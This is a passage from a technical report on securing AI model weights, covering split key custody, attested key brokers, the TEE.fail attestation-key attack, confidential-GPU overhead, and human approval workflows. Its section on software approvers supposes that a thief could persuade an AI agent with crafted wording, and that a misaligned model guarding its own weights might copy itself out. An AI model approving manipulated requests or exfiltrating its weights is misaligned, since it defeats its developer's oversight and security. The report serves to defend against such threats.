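Outside holders could stop a company's leadership from opening a model secretly or under government pressure, but only if employees hold fewer shares than the threshold. In a three-of-five scheme with two outsiders, the three employees can open the model without them. If the outsiders hold three shares instead, they can open it without any employee. A four-of-six scheme with three shares on each side avoids both problems. However, either side can then block access by refusing, which is unavoidable in any scheme that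 requires both sides to agree.

Giving key shares to outsiders would give them real authority over the company. A government with three of the six shares could prevent a developer from recovering its own model, or demand concessions in return for its help. A director may understand the business well, but often depends on management for information about a request. An auditor is more likely to have the technical skill, but may hesitate to refuse a client who pays its fees. An outside holder also adds another organisation for thieves to attack. RAND's fourth security level would bar third parties from any access to weights. One share does not give access by itself, but if the threshold is three, giving shares to three outsiders would clearly break that rule.

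Electoral trustees are a discouraging precedent. Benaloh and colleagues found that trustees drawn from the public rarely have the tools or training to judge what they are decrypting, and mostly press the buttons they are told to. The organiser supplies their software and takes the blame if one of them loses a key, so it has a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys. An AI developer would have the same incentive to copy an outside holder's share, since it would suffer nearly all the harm if the share were lost. Before accepting the role, an outside holder should insist on choosing their own device, seeing the purpose of each request, and getting written confirmation that the developer has no copy of their share.

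An outsider could instead receive a reliable record of every use of the key. Benaloh and colleagues propose a system for elections in which devices hold the shares and decrypt whatever the administrator submits. The devices log each operation, and the administrator must publish the signed records. For a model, an auditor could compare these records with the company's stated uses. The auditor would hold no share, so it could not lose one or delay a restart. However, it would learn of a misuse only afterwards, when the weights might already have been copied.

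## Releasing keys automatically to attested GPU machines

A popular model runs on many servers that restart at all hours, and three officers cannot approve every restart. The developer needs software, called a key broker, that releases the data key, D, without them. A server with a TEE can use attestation to send the broker a hardware-signed statement of the code it is running. The broker compares the statement with the developer's policy and sends D only if they match. An intruder who steals the server's password gains little, because the broker still sends D only to approved code running on genuine hardware.

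### One release, step by step

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, part of a reference design for running other companies' models on a customer's premises, lists what such a system must do. Implementations vary, but a release goes roughly like this:

1. **Boot.** The host computer starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host cannot read it. The hardware and startup software record hashes of the code as it loads. These hashes are called measurements, and changing one line of the serving software changes them.
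2. **Challenge.** The virtual machine asks the broker for a key. The broker replies with a random number, N, which it will accept only once.
3. **Evidence.** The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair with a public half, E. The CPU signs the measurements together with N and E, using an attestation key that its manufacturer has certified. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
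4. **Checks.** The broker traces each signature to the manufacturer's certificate and looks for revoked certificates. It also checks N and compares the measurements and firmware versions with the policy.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the broker has the HSM unwrap D and sends the virtual machine Enc(E, D).
6. **Decryption.** The virtual machine recovers D, decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory and sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted link.

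N prevents a thief from replaying old evidence, and E prevents him from using evidence from another machine. Suppose he connects an ordinary computer to the broker and passes on evidence from a genuine server. The broker accepts the evidence, but it encrypts the key to E before sending it. The thief can't decrypt it because only the genuine server has the matching private key.

The version check in step 4 matters because outdated firmware can still have a valid signature. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a flaw in early 2025 in how AMD chips verify microcode, the lowest level of a processor's software. The flaw let malicious microcode load even with AMD's TEE switched on. A broker that checked only signatures would keep sending keys to chips with that flaw.

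The measurements from step 1 do not cover the weights, which load after the machine has booted. Tinfoil, a company that serves models from TEEs, therefore puts a fingerprint of the weights in the configuration it publishes for each release, and the virtual machine rejects any weights that do not match it.

### What a thief, a host and an administrator each get

Someone who steals the disk gets only the encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key.

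The host's operator might be a cloud provider or a customer running the model in its own building. As long as the hardware works as intended, the operator cannot read the protected memory, but it can copy the encrypted files, switch the machine off, and see when the machine communicates and how much data it sends. NVIDIA says its design protects the model from the infrastructure, the data's owner and the platform's operator. An operator who is also a customer can still query the model and train a copy on its answers.

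Whether a malicious administrator can read the weights depends on which system he administers. If he can log in to the virtual machine, he can read them, so the approved software should not allow logins. Kubernetes distributes programs across a cluster of servers. A version of NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* for Kubernetes also forbids storing model keys in Kubernetes' built-in password store, which cluster administrators can often read.

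The most dangerous administrator is one who can edit the broker's list of approved measurements. He could write a version of the serving software that copies the weights out, add its measurement to the list, and start it on a genuine server. Every signature would be valid, so the broker would send D. Someone who can slip code into the approved software before the developer measures it could steal the weights the same way. Several people therefore still need to approve each change to the software and the policy, even though automatic release means they don't have to approve each use of the key.

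### Stolen attestation keys

Step 4 assumes that only a genuine TEE can sign the evidence. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the *TEE.fail* attack, which undermines this assumption. They say, as quoted in The Hacker News (2025), that they extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's current TEEs for virtual machines, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

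A thief with an attestation key can sign evidence for a TEE that doesn't exist. He copies the approved measurements, includes the broker's N and his own E, and receives D on an unprotected computer. The researchers showed that extracted keys also defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and let an attacker run AI workloads outside any TEE. SecurityWeek quotes them as explaining that NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust.

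TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. According to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker has to place a small device at one of the server's memory slots and also compromise its operating system kernel. He says the attack takes three minutes, and the equipment costs about $1,000 according to Unmitigated Risk. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the latest Intel and AMD servers use, while two related attacks from a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4.

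Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Physical attacks fall outside commercial vendors' threat models, so developers can't expect a patch for existing servers.

How much this matters depends on whose building the server is in. A developer that runs its own guarded data centre can keep strangers away from the memory slots. A customer who runs the developer's model on its own premises has physical access to the server, time to work on it and control of the operating system, and the developer wants to keep the weights from that customer.

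If the broker accepts evidence from any genuine chip, a thief could bypass the guards by buying a server, extracting its attestation key at home, and using the key to forge evidence. Each chip usually has its own attestation key, so the developer can register the keys of its own chips and have the broker refuse all others. The thief would then have to reach one of the registered machines.

An attacker may not need the data key either. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in a TEE's encrypted memory.

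### What current GPUs support and what it costs

NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, shipped with a confidential mode in 2023. In the next generation, Blackwell, the protected area can include all eight GPUs in a server, with encrypted NVLink connections between them. On the B300, a customer's protected area can also be a partition of the switch that joins the GPUs, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of serving speed. NVIDIA advertises that its newer Vera Rubin racks protect all 72 of their GPUs, but the measurements below cover at most eight.

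Companies already use the technology for proprietary models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names a system from Dell and SpaceXAI that uses Blackwell GPUs to protect weights on customers' premises, and another from Deepgram and Fortanix for voice models. The document is marketing material and doesn't explain who controls the brokers.

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in this mode. The slowdown occurs on the way into and out of the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured it by running the same work with and without protection on one server with eight B200s. Sending the GPU a single command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

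Producing one token, a word or fragment of a word, can take nearly 200 such commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands, protection made each step 2.4 times as slow when the CPU sent them one by one. When the CPU sent them all as one prepared package, the step took only 4% longer. The cost of protection therefore depends heavily on the serving software:

| Work on B200 GPUs | GPUs | Cost of protection |
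|---|---|---|
| Serving an 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% less output |
| Serving a 72-billion-weight model, modified software | 1 | 1.2% less (median); 6.5% at worst |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model, long answers | 4 | 1.5% less |
| Same model, long answers | 8 | About 3% less |
| Same model, short answers | 8 | 14% less |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% longer per step |
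| Same training, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% longer per step |

Short answers have more overhead per token because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the question, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Their favourable results also depend on software changes that the common serving programs do not yet include. *The Serialized Bridge* reports a 26% loss on the B300 with one widely used program, compared with 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000, and warns that the percentage loss grows as GPUs get faster. Both studies attribute the loss to the path between CPU and GPU. A developer that turns on confidential mode without changing its software should probably expect to lose a quarter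 to a third of its speed, and to recover most of that after tuning.

Loading weights into a GPU is much slower in confidential mode, but a server rarely does it. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes a second in different tests with protection, compared with 51.6 without it. Eight B200s, with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, couldn't hold a two-terabyte checkpoint, but they could hold its trillion weights if the developer stored them at one byte each. Each GPU would then receive 125 gigabytes, and loading them in parallel would take between 13 and 36 seconds instead of two or three. Fetching that terabyte over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take longer, about 13 minutes, with or without protection.

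The delay matters more to a service that often switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues that found swapping models took longer under protection. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the startup of the virtual machine, so the full delay after a restart is unclear.

Much less is known about training. The extra 13% in the table comes entirely from encrypting the data the GPUs send each other. All eight GPUs were in one server, whereas frontier training runs use thousands across many servers. A GPU can normally send data straight to the network card, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data passes through the CPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this longer route. A standard called TDISP would bring the network card inside the protected area and restore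 the direct route, but their system lacked the hardware and driver support for it.

Until someone publishes measurements across many servers, a developer has little basis for assuming it could afford a protected frontier training run. It could still encrypt each checkpoint as the cluster writes it and use attestation only for serving, but the weights would then be in plaintext throughout training.

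### Splitting the broker

With automatic release, whoever controls the broker can obtain the key to every checkpoint it serves. Keeping K in an HSM doesn't prevent this if the HSM unwraps any data key the broker requests.

The broker can also stop the service. Servers already running continue without it, but none can restart. NVIDIA requires the system to refuse a key when any part of the evidence or policy fails to match. This is right for security, but a routine firmware update could lock out a whole fleet if nobody has added the new version to the policy.

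The broker may also depend on another company to check evidence. Cohere, which develops language models, lets customers verify its servers before sending them data. The customer's computer checks the evidence from AMD's CPU, but NVIDIA's online service checks the evidence from the GPU. A broker built this way would accept a fake GPU if someone compromised NVIDIA's service, and might release no keys while that service was down.

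A developer can avoid relying on a single broker by using the threshold decryption described earlier. Suppose three organisations each run a broker, each broker has one share of the private wrapping key, and any two can decrypt. A server that needs D gets a challenge from each of two brokers and sends its evidence to both. Each broker checks the evidence independently and returns a partial result encrypted to E. The server combines the two results inside its TEE to recover D, and no broker ever has D or the whole private key.

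This arrangement helps with outages as well as theft. If a single broker is offline 1% of the time, servers cannot restart for about 88 hours a year. If any two of three brokers are enough and they fail independently, the figure drops to about 2.6 hours. By the same calculation, if each broker has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a thief has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of controlling at least two.

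The arithmetic assumes the brokers are independent, which is hard to arrange. If all three download their policy from the same place, one administrator can change it for all of them. They should approve changes separately and preferably run different software. All three also trust the same chip manufacturers, so a thief with a stolen attestation key would fool every broker at once. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the total chance of theft rises to about 1 in 770, and adding more brokers would barely reduce it. Splitting the broker mainly protects against the brokers' own staff and intruders in their systems.

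Each broker could also run inside a TEE, so that the company hosting it cannot copy its share. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD chips because both makers encrypt memory deterministically, so using a different brand for each broker would not remove this shared weakness. Putting the brokers in separate guarded buildings would help more against this attack, since the thief would have to reach each machine. Keeping one share in an HSM would provide more diversity than using a second brand of CPU.

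A broker in a TEE has to recover its own share after a restart. It could store the share encrypted under a key that only that chip can derive, but the share would then be lost if the processor failed. Alternatively, officers could load the share from a backup, much as they unseal Vault. With a two-of-three threshold, the developer still has access when one broker's share is missing, which gives the officers time to meet and restore it.

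### RAND's rule for the fourth security level

RAND goes further for its fourth security level, recommending that the key that encrypts the weights be generated inside the TEE and stay there. No officer, broker or HSM administrator would ever have the key, so a thief could not get it from them.

Taken literally, the rule makes backup impossible. If the machine fails, its encrypted checkpoint becomes unreadable, so the developer needs a second machine with its own copy under its own key. The rule also suits large services poorly, because a thousand servers would each need a different key and could not share one encrypted file. Storing a separate two-terabyte copy for each would take two petabytes. A server that already had the weights would also have to decide which other machines to trust and send the weights to each over an encrypted connection. An attacker who forged an attestation at that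 point would get the weights themselves.

A looser reading treats all the developer's attested machines as one protected area. The TEE that saves the checkpoint generates D and wraps it under a public key whose private key the holders jointly control. Other TEEs can then obtain D through the split broker. D never exists in plaintext outside a TEE, the checkpoint survives if a machine breaks, and all the machines can use the same encrypted file. But D moves between machines, so this version fits the purpose of RAND's rule better than its wording. It is probably the only workable version for most developers. The strict version might suit a single archived copy, if the developer could accept losing it.

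Neither reading protects against physical attacks on the TEE. The keys that the TEE.fail researchers extracted were supposed to stay inside one as well.

### Formats for the release policy

A broker needs a policy that software can check. Two Internet-Drafts, which are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not standards, cover parts of the problem. Sharif proposes signing model weights and attesting where they are deployed. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026) would require a limited authorisation for each release, or narrow class of releases, of weights or other revealing data, such as a model's internal activations.

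OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, published in September 2026, is closer to a working system. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes it. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence a server must present. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign it, so neither can change the agreed policy alone. The broker must be set in advance to accept a particular manifest. Otherwise a thief could write his own, sign it twice and submit it with a request for the key.

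The manifest can also require a server to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the server must stop serving the model and wipe its key. This would let a developer withdraw a model from a customer who breaks the contract, but it makes the broker's reliability more important. If servers had to renew every hour, a two-hour broker outage would stop all of them, even those that didn't need to restart. The rule also wouldn't stop a thief who had obtained D with forged evidence, because the thief could use software that ignores it.

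The specification has not reached version 1.0, and the public tests prove little about hardware. In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key to a server with the approved measurement and refused it to one with a different measurement, but software simulated the evidence for both. Help Net Security notes that the 91-case test suite uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in two commercial clouds.

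The company acknowledges that physical attacks remain a problem. Even a broker that follows the manifest perfectly cannot distinguish a genuine TEE's signature from one made by a thief with the TEE's attestation key. Siddique adds that a matching measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. The broker will send the key to an approved serving program even if that program has a function for exporting the weights.

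## How human approval fits into training and serving

With attestation, a developer can release data keys without a person approving each release, but people still have to decide what the automatic system may do. How much they can decide case by case depends on how often the machines need a key.

### What a ten-minute wait costs a training run

A training run loads its latest checkpoint every time it restarts, and large runs restart often. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a study of network failures in AI clusters. The GPUs work in step, so if one fails, all the others can stop. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for tasks such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those had confirmed or suspected hardware causes.

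That makes about eight unexpected restarts a day. If people had to approve the release of the data key each time, and approval took ten minutes, the cluster would wait for 80 of the day's 1,440 minutes. This 5.6% loss is equivalent to leaving 910 of the GPUs switched off for the whole run. Approval would probably take longer at night. If each approval took an hour during eight hours of the night, the loss would rise to nearly 15%.

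The same calculation works for other cluster sizes. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server has eight GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes.

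| GPUs | Interruptions per day | Time lost to ten-minute approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3 | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 5.6% |
| 32,000 | 9 | 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 56% |

The last row is less certain than the others because it is nearly three times what the failure rate at 32,000 GPUs implies. But even at that smaller size, waiting ten minutes for approval at each failure would more than double the time lost to failures, which was only 3–5% of Meta's run.

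At 100,000 GPUs, recovery takes up to ten minutes, which leaves eight of every 18 minutes for training. Waiting another ten minutes for approval would make each stop longer than the average gap between failures, and the cluster would hardly train at all. To avoid stopping the whole cluster, Salpekar and colleagues divide it into groups of thousands of GPUs that each train a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. If each group had 4,000 GPUs, ten-minute approvals would take up only about 2% of the cluster's time, but somebody would have to answer a request every 18 minutes, day and night.

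In that design, the restarting group copies the current state of the model from healthy GPUs in tens of seconds, instead of opening a stored checkpoint. The holders of the wrapping key have no control over that transfer. The developer has to control which machines can join the cluster, because a machine that joins can receive the weights without a data key.

Automatic key release should add very little delay when a restart does use a stored checkpoint. *FFTrainer* (2025), a proposal for faster recovery, describes how new machines spend minutes copying hundreds of gigabytes per GPU to local storage before each process loads its part of the checkpoint. The copying doesn't require the key, so a broker can check the machines' attestation during the copy.

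### Machines that start and stop with demand

A service that runs a model starts more machines when traffic rises. Suppose it uses 1,000 machines at midday and 600 at night. If it starts the other 400 over four hours each morning, someone would have to approve one every 36 seconds. Approving them in batches of 50 would still take eight approvals each morning, and extra machines for a sudden burst of traffic at another time would have to wait for approval. The developer could leave all 1,000 running, but it would then pay for 400 idle machines every night and keep plaintext weights on them.

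These approvals would also achieve little, because a person can only trust what a screen displays and can't check a machine's code and chip as a broker can.

### Which decisions to leave to people

The practical answer is for people to set limits in advance and for the broker to release keys within them. A developer might divide the decisions like this:

| Event | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A server restarts with approved software | Broker |
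| A registered spare replaces a broken server | Broker |
| The service adds machines, up to an approved maximum | Broker |
| Engineers want to install new software or firmware | Several people, before installation |
| The company wants to run the model at a new site | Several people, including an executive |
| Someone wants another full copy of the weights | Several people, including an executive |
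| Someone wants to change the broker's policy or the list of approvers | Several people, with at least as high a threshold |
| An engineer wants to inspect the weights | A second person, for a limited time |

Meta's figures suggest that this division would barely slow a training run. The 47 planned interruptions included firmware upgrades and configuration changes, the events most likely to change the measurements a broker checks. They came less than once a day, and staff knew about them beforehand, so approvers could have decided while the job was still running. Meta's automation handled nearly all the other interruptions, and only three in 54 days needed significant manual work.

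For a training run, the approval could specify the model, the cluster, the approved software, the registered servers and spares, and an end date. The broker could then handle hundreds of restarts under that one approval. Spares are easy to forget, but if a server breaks and its replacement isn't registered, the job stops until the approvers are available.

### Permissions that expire

Engineers sometimes need to inspect the weights directly. Salpekar and colleagues describe a hardware fault that corrupted 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion. To find the faulty machine, staff had to work out which server had held those weights. Such investigations took several hours to several days.

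Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends that nobody at an AI developer have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would ask a colleague for access, explain why the work required it, and receive it for a limited time. This reduces what a thief gains by taking over an account, since most accounts have no access at any given moment. The right length depends on the work. An eight-hour permission would run out during a long investigation, but renewing it would give a colleague a chance to ask how the work was going. A 30-day permission would avoid the interruption but would leave the account with access for weeks after the employee had finished.

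Permissions for machines need time limits too. If people withdraw approval from a site, the delay before its machines stop has three parts: the time until the broker learns of the change, the time left on each machine's current permission, and the time the machine takes to shut down and erase its keys. If the broker updates its policy every five minutes, permissions last an hour, and shutdown takes ten minutes, the longest delay is 75 minutes. An intruder with a ten-gigabit connection could copy a two-terabyte checkpoint more than twice in that time. If the developer capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, the intruder would get 4.5 gigabytes, or about 0.2% of the checkpoint.

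Shortening each permission to five minutes would reduce the longest delay to 20 minutes, but a broker outage of a few minutes would then stop the service. Withdrawing permission does not affect someone who has already copied the data key and the encrypted file.

A training cluster can depend less on the broker by caching data keys, which means keeping them in protected memory between restarts. At the rate of unexpected failures in Meta's Llama 3 run, there would be about a 28% chance of at least one failure during a one-hour broker outage. At 100,000 GPUs, the chance would be about 96%, which makes caching much more attractive. The cluster needs to keep only the keys to its last one or two checkpoints. If it saved a checkpoint every hour for 54 days and cached every key, an intruder could find nearly 1,300 of them. Keeping only two still leaves the newest checkpoint exposed, which is usually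 the one a thief wants most.

### Access in an emergency

Eventually, a service will fail in a way that the broker's rules do not cover, while the usual approvers are asleep or travelling. One solution is an emergency account that can skip the approval, but a thief who gained access to that account could skip it too. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the approval of security-related code, and mentions "force submit" features as one way to do so. Such exceptions build up in practice, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's next steps.

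A safer emergency procedure keeps the number of required approvals the same and makes approvers easier to reach. Suppose each person is unreachable 20% of the time. If an operation requires two approvers from a group of three, too few are available 10% of the time. With a group of six, that falls to 0.16%. The larger group also gives a thief more people to target. If he has a 1% chance of compromising any given approver, his chance of compromising two rises from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 680. The added risk may be acceptable for restarting approved software at an approved site, but not for making a new copy of the weights.

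The emergency group should therefore have narrower powers than the normal approvers. It could restart a service or admit a replacement server, but not approve new code, add approvers or export anything. Every use of these powers should alert the whole group, and someone who was not involved should review it the next day. If Meta's three manual interventions in 54 days are typical, a developer would have time to investigate each case properly.

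### RAND's limits for the third security level

RAND's rules for its third security level put numbers on who should have access. Besides getting several people, including an executive, to approve each full copy of the weights, the organisation must decide in advance how many copies it will allow, and record each one. RAND also limits the number of people with each kind of access:

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
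|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a strict limit on output | 100 |
| Working with the weights directly on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

Under RAND's rules, nobody has permanent access, and two people must approve any update to sensitive code. Security staff must also review each sensitive action in advance, which RAND admits may cause a significant delay. Ordinary use of the model is exempt. A training job, however, reads and changes the weights directly, so a developer could follow the review rule only if security staff reviewed the job once and treated its restarts as part of the same action.

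The limit on people matters partly because small leaks add up. RAND suggests, as an example, a quota of one gigabyte of results a month for each approved researcher. It also advises developers to assume that a thief would compress the weights to four bits each, so a trillion weights would take up 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need about 42 years to take out that much, but 50 working together would need ten months. Fifty full quotas would also far exceed the limit in another of RAND's examples, which caps total output at 1% of the weights' size each year. A developer therefore has to set one total for everyone before dividing it into quotas.

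RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a developer cut that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND proposes giving most researchers restricted software that lets them work with a model without reading its weights. It acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings don't restrict users this way and instead give them full access.

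### What Anthropic has disclosed

In July 2023 Anthropic said it was putting two-party control into practice. By May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it reported having a working system. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. In its report, Anthropic describes this as control over access and does not mention splitting an encryption key. In split-custody terms, the system is closest to quorum approval with a threshold of two, counting the requester.

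Anthropic presented two-party control as one of more than 100 security controls, along with limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It said that two-party control makes the takeover of a single account less likely to expose the weights, which is a more modest claim than stopping a dishonest employee. Its policy at the time distinguished "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have permanent access or can request it for a limited time. The ASL-3 standard, the protections Anthropic was introducing, covered only the basic insiders. Most employees who can use the two-party procedure are therefore sophisticated insiders, whom the standard did not promise to stop. The procedure may still obstruct them, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against them.

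The policy behind that standard has since changed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that older versions tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is built around a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, the first of which has a section on notable security controls. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that the company removes some details from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but that all full-time employees can read the complete version. The May 2025 account is good evidence of what Anthropic did then, but it may no longer match current practice in every detail.

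### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Anthropic's two-party control applies to its own employees, but its models also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic says such partners must have equivalent protections, including approval of access for model deployments. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic was nevertheless breaking its own policy.

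Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers Anthropic had to resist. Habryka reasoned that such a team at a cloud provider, with a senior executive's support, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude and could extract the weights from memory. He objected that the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver, though he didn't think its choice of providers was especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three providers would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year.

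Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that the policy excluded sophisticated insiders and that this exclusion covered Habryka's scenario. He doubted that executives would agree to such a theft. Habryka objected that this reading would count two or three thousand people as insiders, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the number. He later explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to weights, and that he considered Anthropic well protected against partner staff who could reach only the machines. He said he would press for clearer wording in the policy's next version.

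Habryka seems to have the better case on the wording, because the policy's explanation of insiders is a footnote to the words "internal employees". The public evidence does not settle the separate question of whether cloud staff could steal the weights. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that AWS designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, whatever their privileges. This design protects strongly against a dishonest administrator but less so against physical attack, as TEE.fail showed for comparable protections.

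### Whether a second approver catches anything

Two approvers are better than one only if the second checks independently. Suppose each person would miss 50% of bad requests. If they judge independently, 25% of bad requests get past both. But the second person may see that a trusted colleague has already approved a request and agree without checking it. If that happens 80% of the time, 45% get through, barely fewer than the 50% that would get past one approver.

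The deceived cryptocurrency signers and the passive election trustees described earlier give reason for pessimism about human approval. But neither case shows how often an attentive engineer would catch a suspicious request from someone on the same team, and a colleague may know things about the requester that don't appear on a screen. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking sensitive information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. An approver who knows the requester can act on such a worry immediately if refusing is easy and carries no penalty.

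Frequent prompts make approvers less attentive. From its second security level up, RAND wants staff to use a hardware key for every sensitive interaction, or whenever a short period such as 60 seconds has passed since they last did so. This is reasonable for a login, which only has to show that the right person is present. But approving someone else's request requires judgment, and a person who touches the same key dozens of times a day may approve a request without reading it. A thief with one stolen account could exploit this by sending requests until a tired colleague accepts one. The developer can require a different action for approval than for login, such as typing the checkpoint's name, and block an account after a few of its requests are refused.

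The requester should not choose the approver. If one of 19 possible approvers is an accomplice, a dishonest requester who can choose will always pick him. If the system chooses at random, each request has about a 5% chance of going to him. That chance rises to 42% over ten requests, so the system also has to detect when someone keeps withdrawing requests and submitting new ones.

A developer's security team could measure how well approvers perform by submitting fake access requests. RAND recommends a similar test for employees, sending them fake phishing messages to find those who need more training. The team would need to submit a fair number of fakes, because if approvers reject all of 20, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 60 rejections in a row, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Expecting an occasional fake would also give approvers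 a reason to read every request.

### Whether software can be an approver

An AI agent could read every request at any hour without tiring. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files and for small updates to changes that people had already approved. It presented this as an addition to its reviews. A developer might be tempted to go further and have an agent give one of the two approvals for access to weights.

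Replacing one of two human approvers with an agent can let fewer bad requests through, provided nobody has tampered with the agent. Suppose each person misses half of bad requests and the agent misses a tenth. If their errors are independent, two people would let 25% through, while one person and the agent would let 5% through. But if a thief controls the account that runs the agent, or finds wording that reliably persuades it, the agent approves everything he sends. Only the one person can then stop him, and half of his requests succeed.

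The developer can get most of the benefit by giving the agent the power to refuse but not to approve. Two people must still approve each request, and the agent must not refuse it. Under the same assumptions, 2.5% of bad requests get through when the agent works properly. If a thief controls the agent, 25% get through, which is no worse than having two people and no agent. Running several copies of the same model would add little, because wording that gets a bad request past one copy would probably get it past the others.

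An agent that guards the weights of the model it runs on also has an unusual conflict of interest. If that model were misaligned and tried to copy itself out, it would already have one of the permissions it needed. Even a limited power to refuse creates a risk. If the agent rejects 2% of legitimate requests, staff will need a way to overrule it, and a thief will try to use that route too. Overruling the agent should therefore require a third person, who has not already approved the request.

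## Rotating keys, refreshing shares and re-encrypting checkpoints

A developer that keeps a model for years will see key holders resign, devices fail and perhaps keys leak. It has three ways to respond. Suppose that storage holds Enc(D, W) and Enc(K, D), and that five people have shares of K:

- Rewrapping replaces Enc(K, D) with Enc(K′, D), where K′ is a new wrapping key. It changes less than a hundred bytes per checkpoint.
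- Share refresh gives the holders new shares of the same K and changes nothing in storage.
- Re-encryption decrypts the weights and encrypts them again under a new data key, D′. It rewrites the whole checkpoint.

Refreshing shares does nothing about a stolen K, because K stays the same. Rewrapping does nothing about a stolen D for the same reason.

| Event | Response | What may stay exposed |
|---|---|---|
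| A holder loses a share | Rebuild the share, then refresh all shares in case somebody finds the lost one | Nothing, if the other holders erase their old shares |
| A holder leaves | Refresh the shares for a group without that person | K, if enough old shares survive |
| A thief copies K | Create K′ and rewrap every data key; re-encrypt any checkpoint whose wrapped key the thief could have copied | Checkpoints the thief has already copied |
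| A thief copies D | Re-encrypt that checkpoint and delete the old version | Any old version the thief has already copied |

### Rewrapping

An HSM can rewrap a data key D internally. It receives Enc(K, D), unwraps D, encrypts it under K′ and returns the result, so D never leaves the device unencrypted. HashiCorp's *Re-wrapping data after encryption key rotation* covers a similar function in Vault for data that Vault encrypts but does not store. According to *Rewrap Guide*, the manual for a file-encryption tool built on Vault, rewrapping changes the small key files and leaves the large encrypted files as they were.

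Re-encrypting the data keys takes little time. A 54-day training run with hourly checkpoints has 1,296 data keys, totaling about 41 kilobytes. If the HSM took ten milliseconds per key, it would re-encrypt them all in 13 seconds.

Threshold decryption makes the job harder to do safely, because the holders' devices have to help unwrap every data key and one machine ends up with all 1,296. An intruder on that machine could steal the keys to every checkpoint at once. The developer should run the job in a TEE or on an isolated computer, preferably in small batches.

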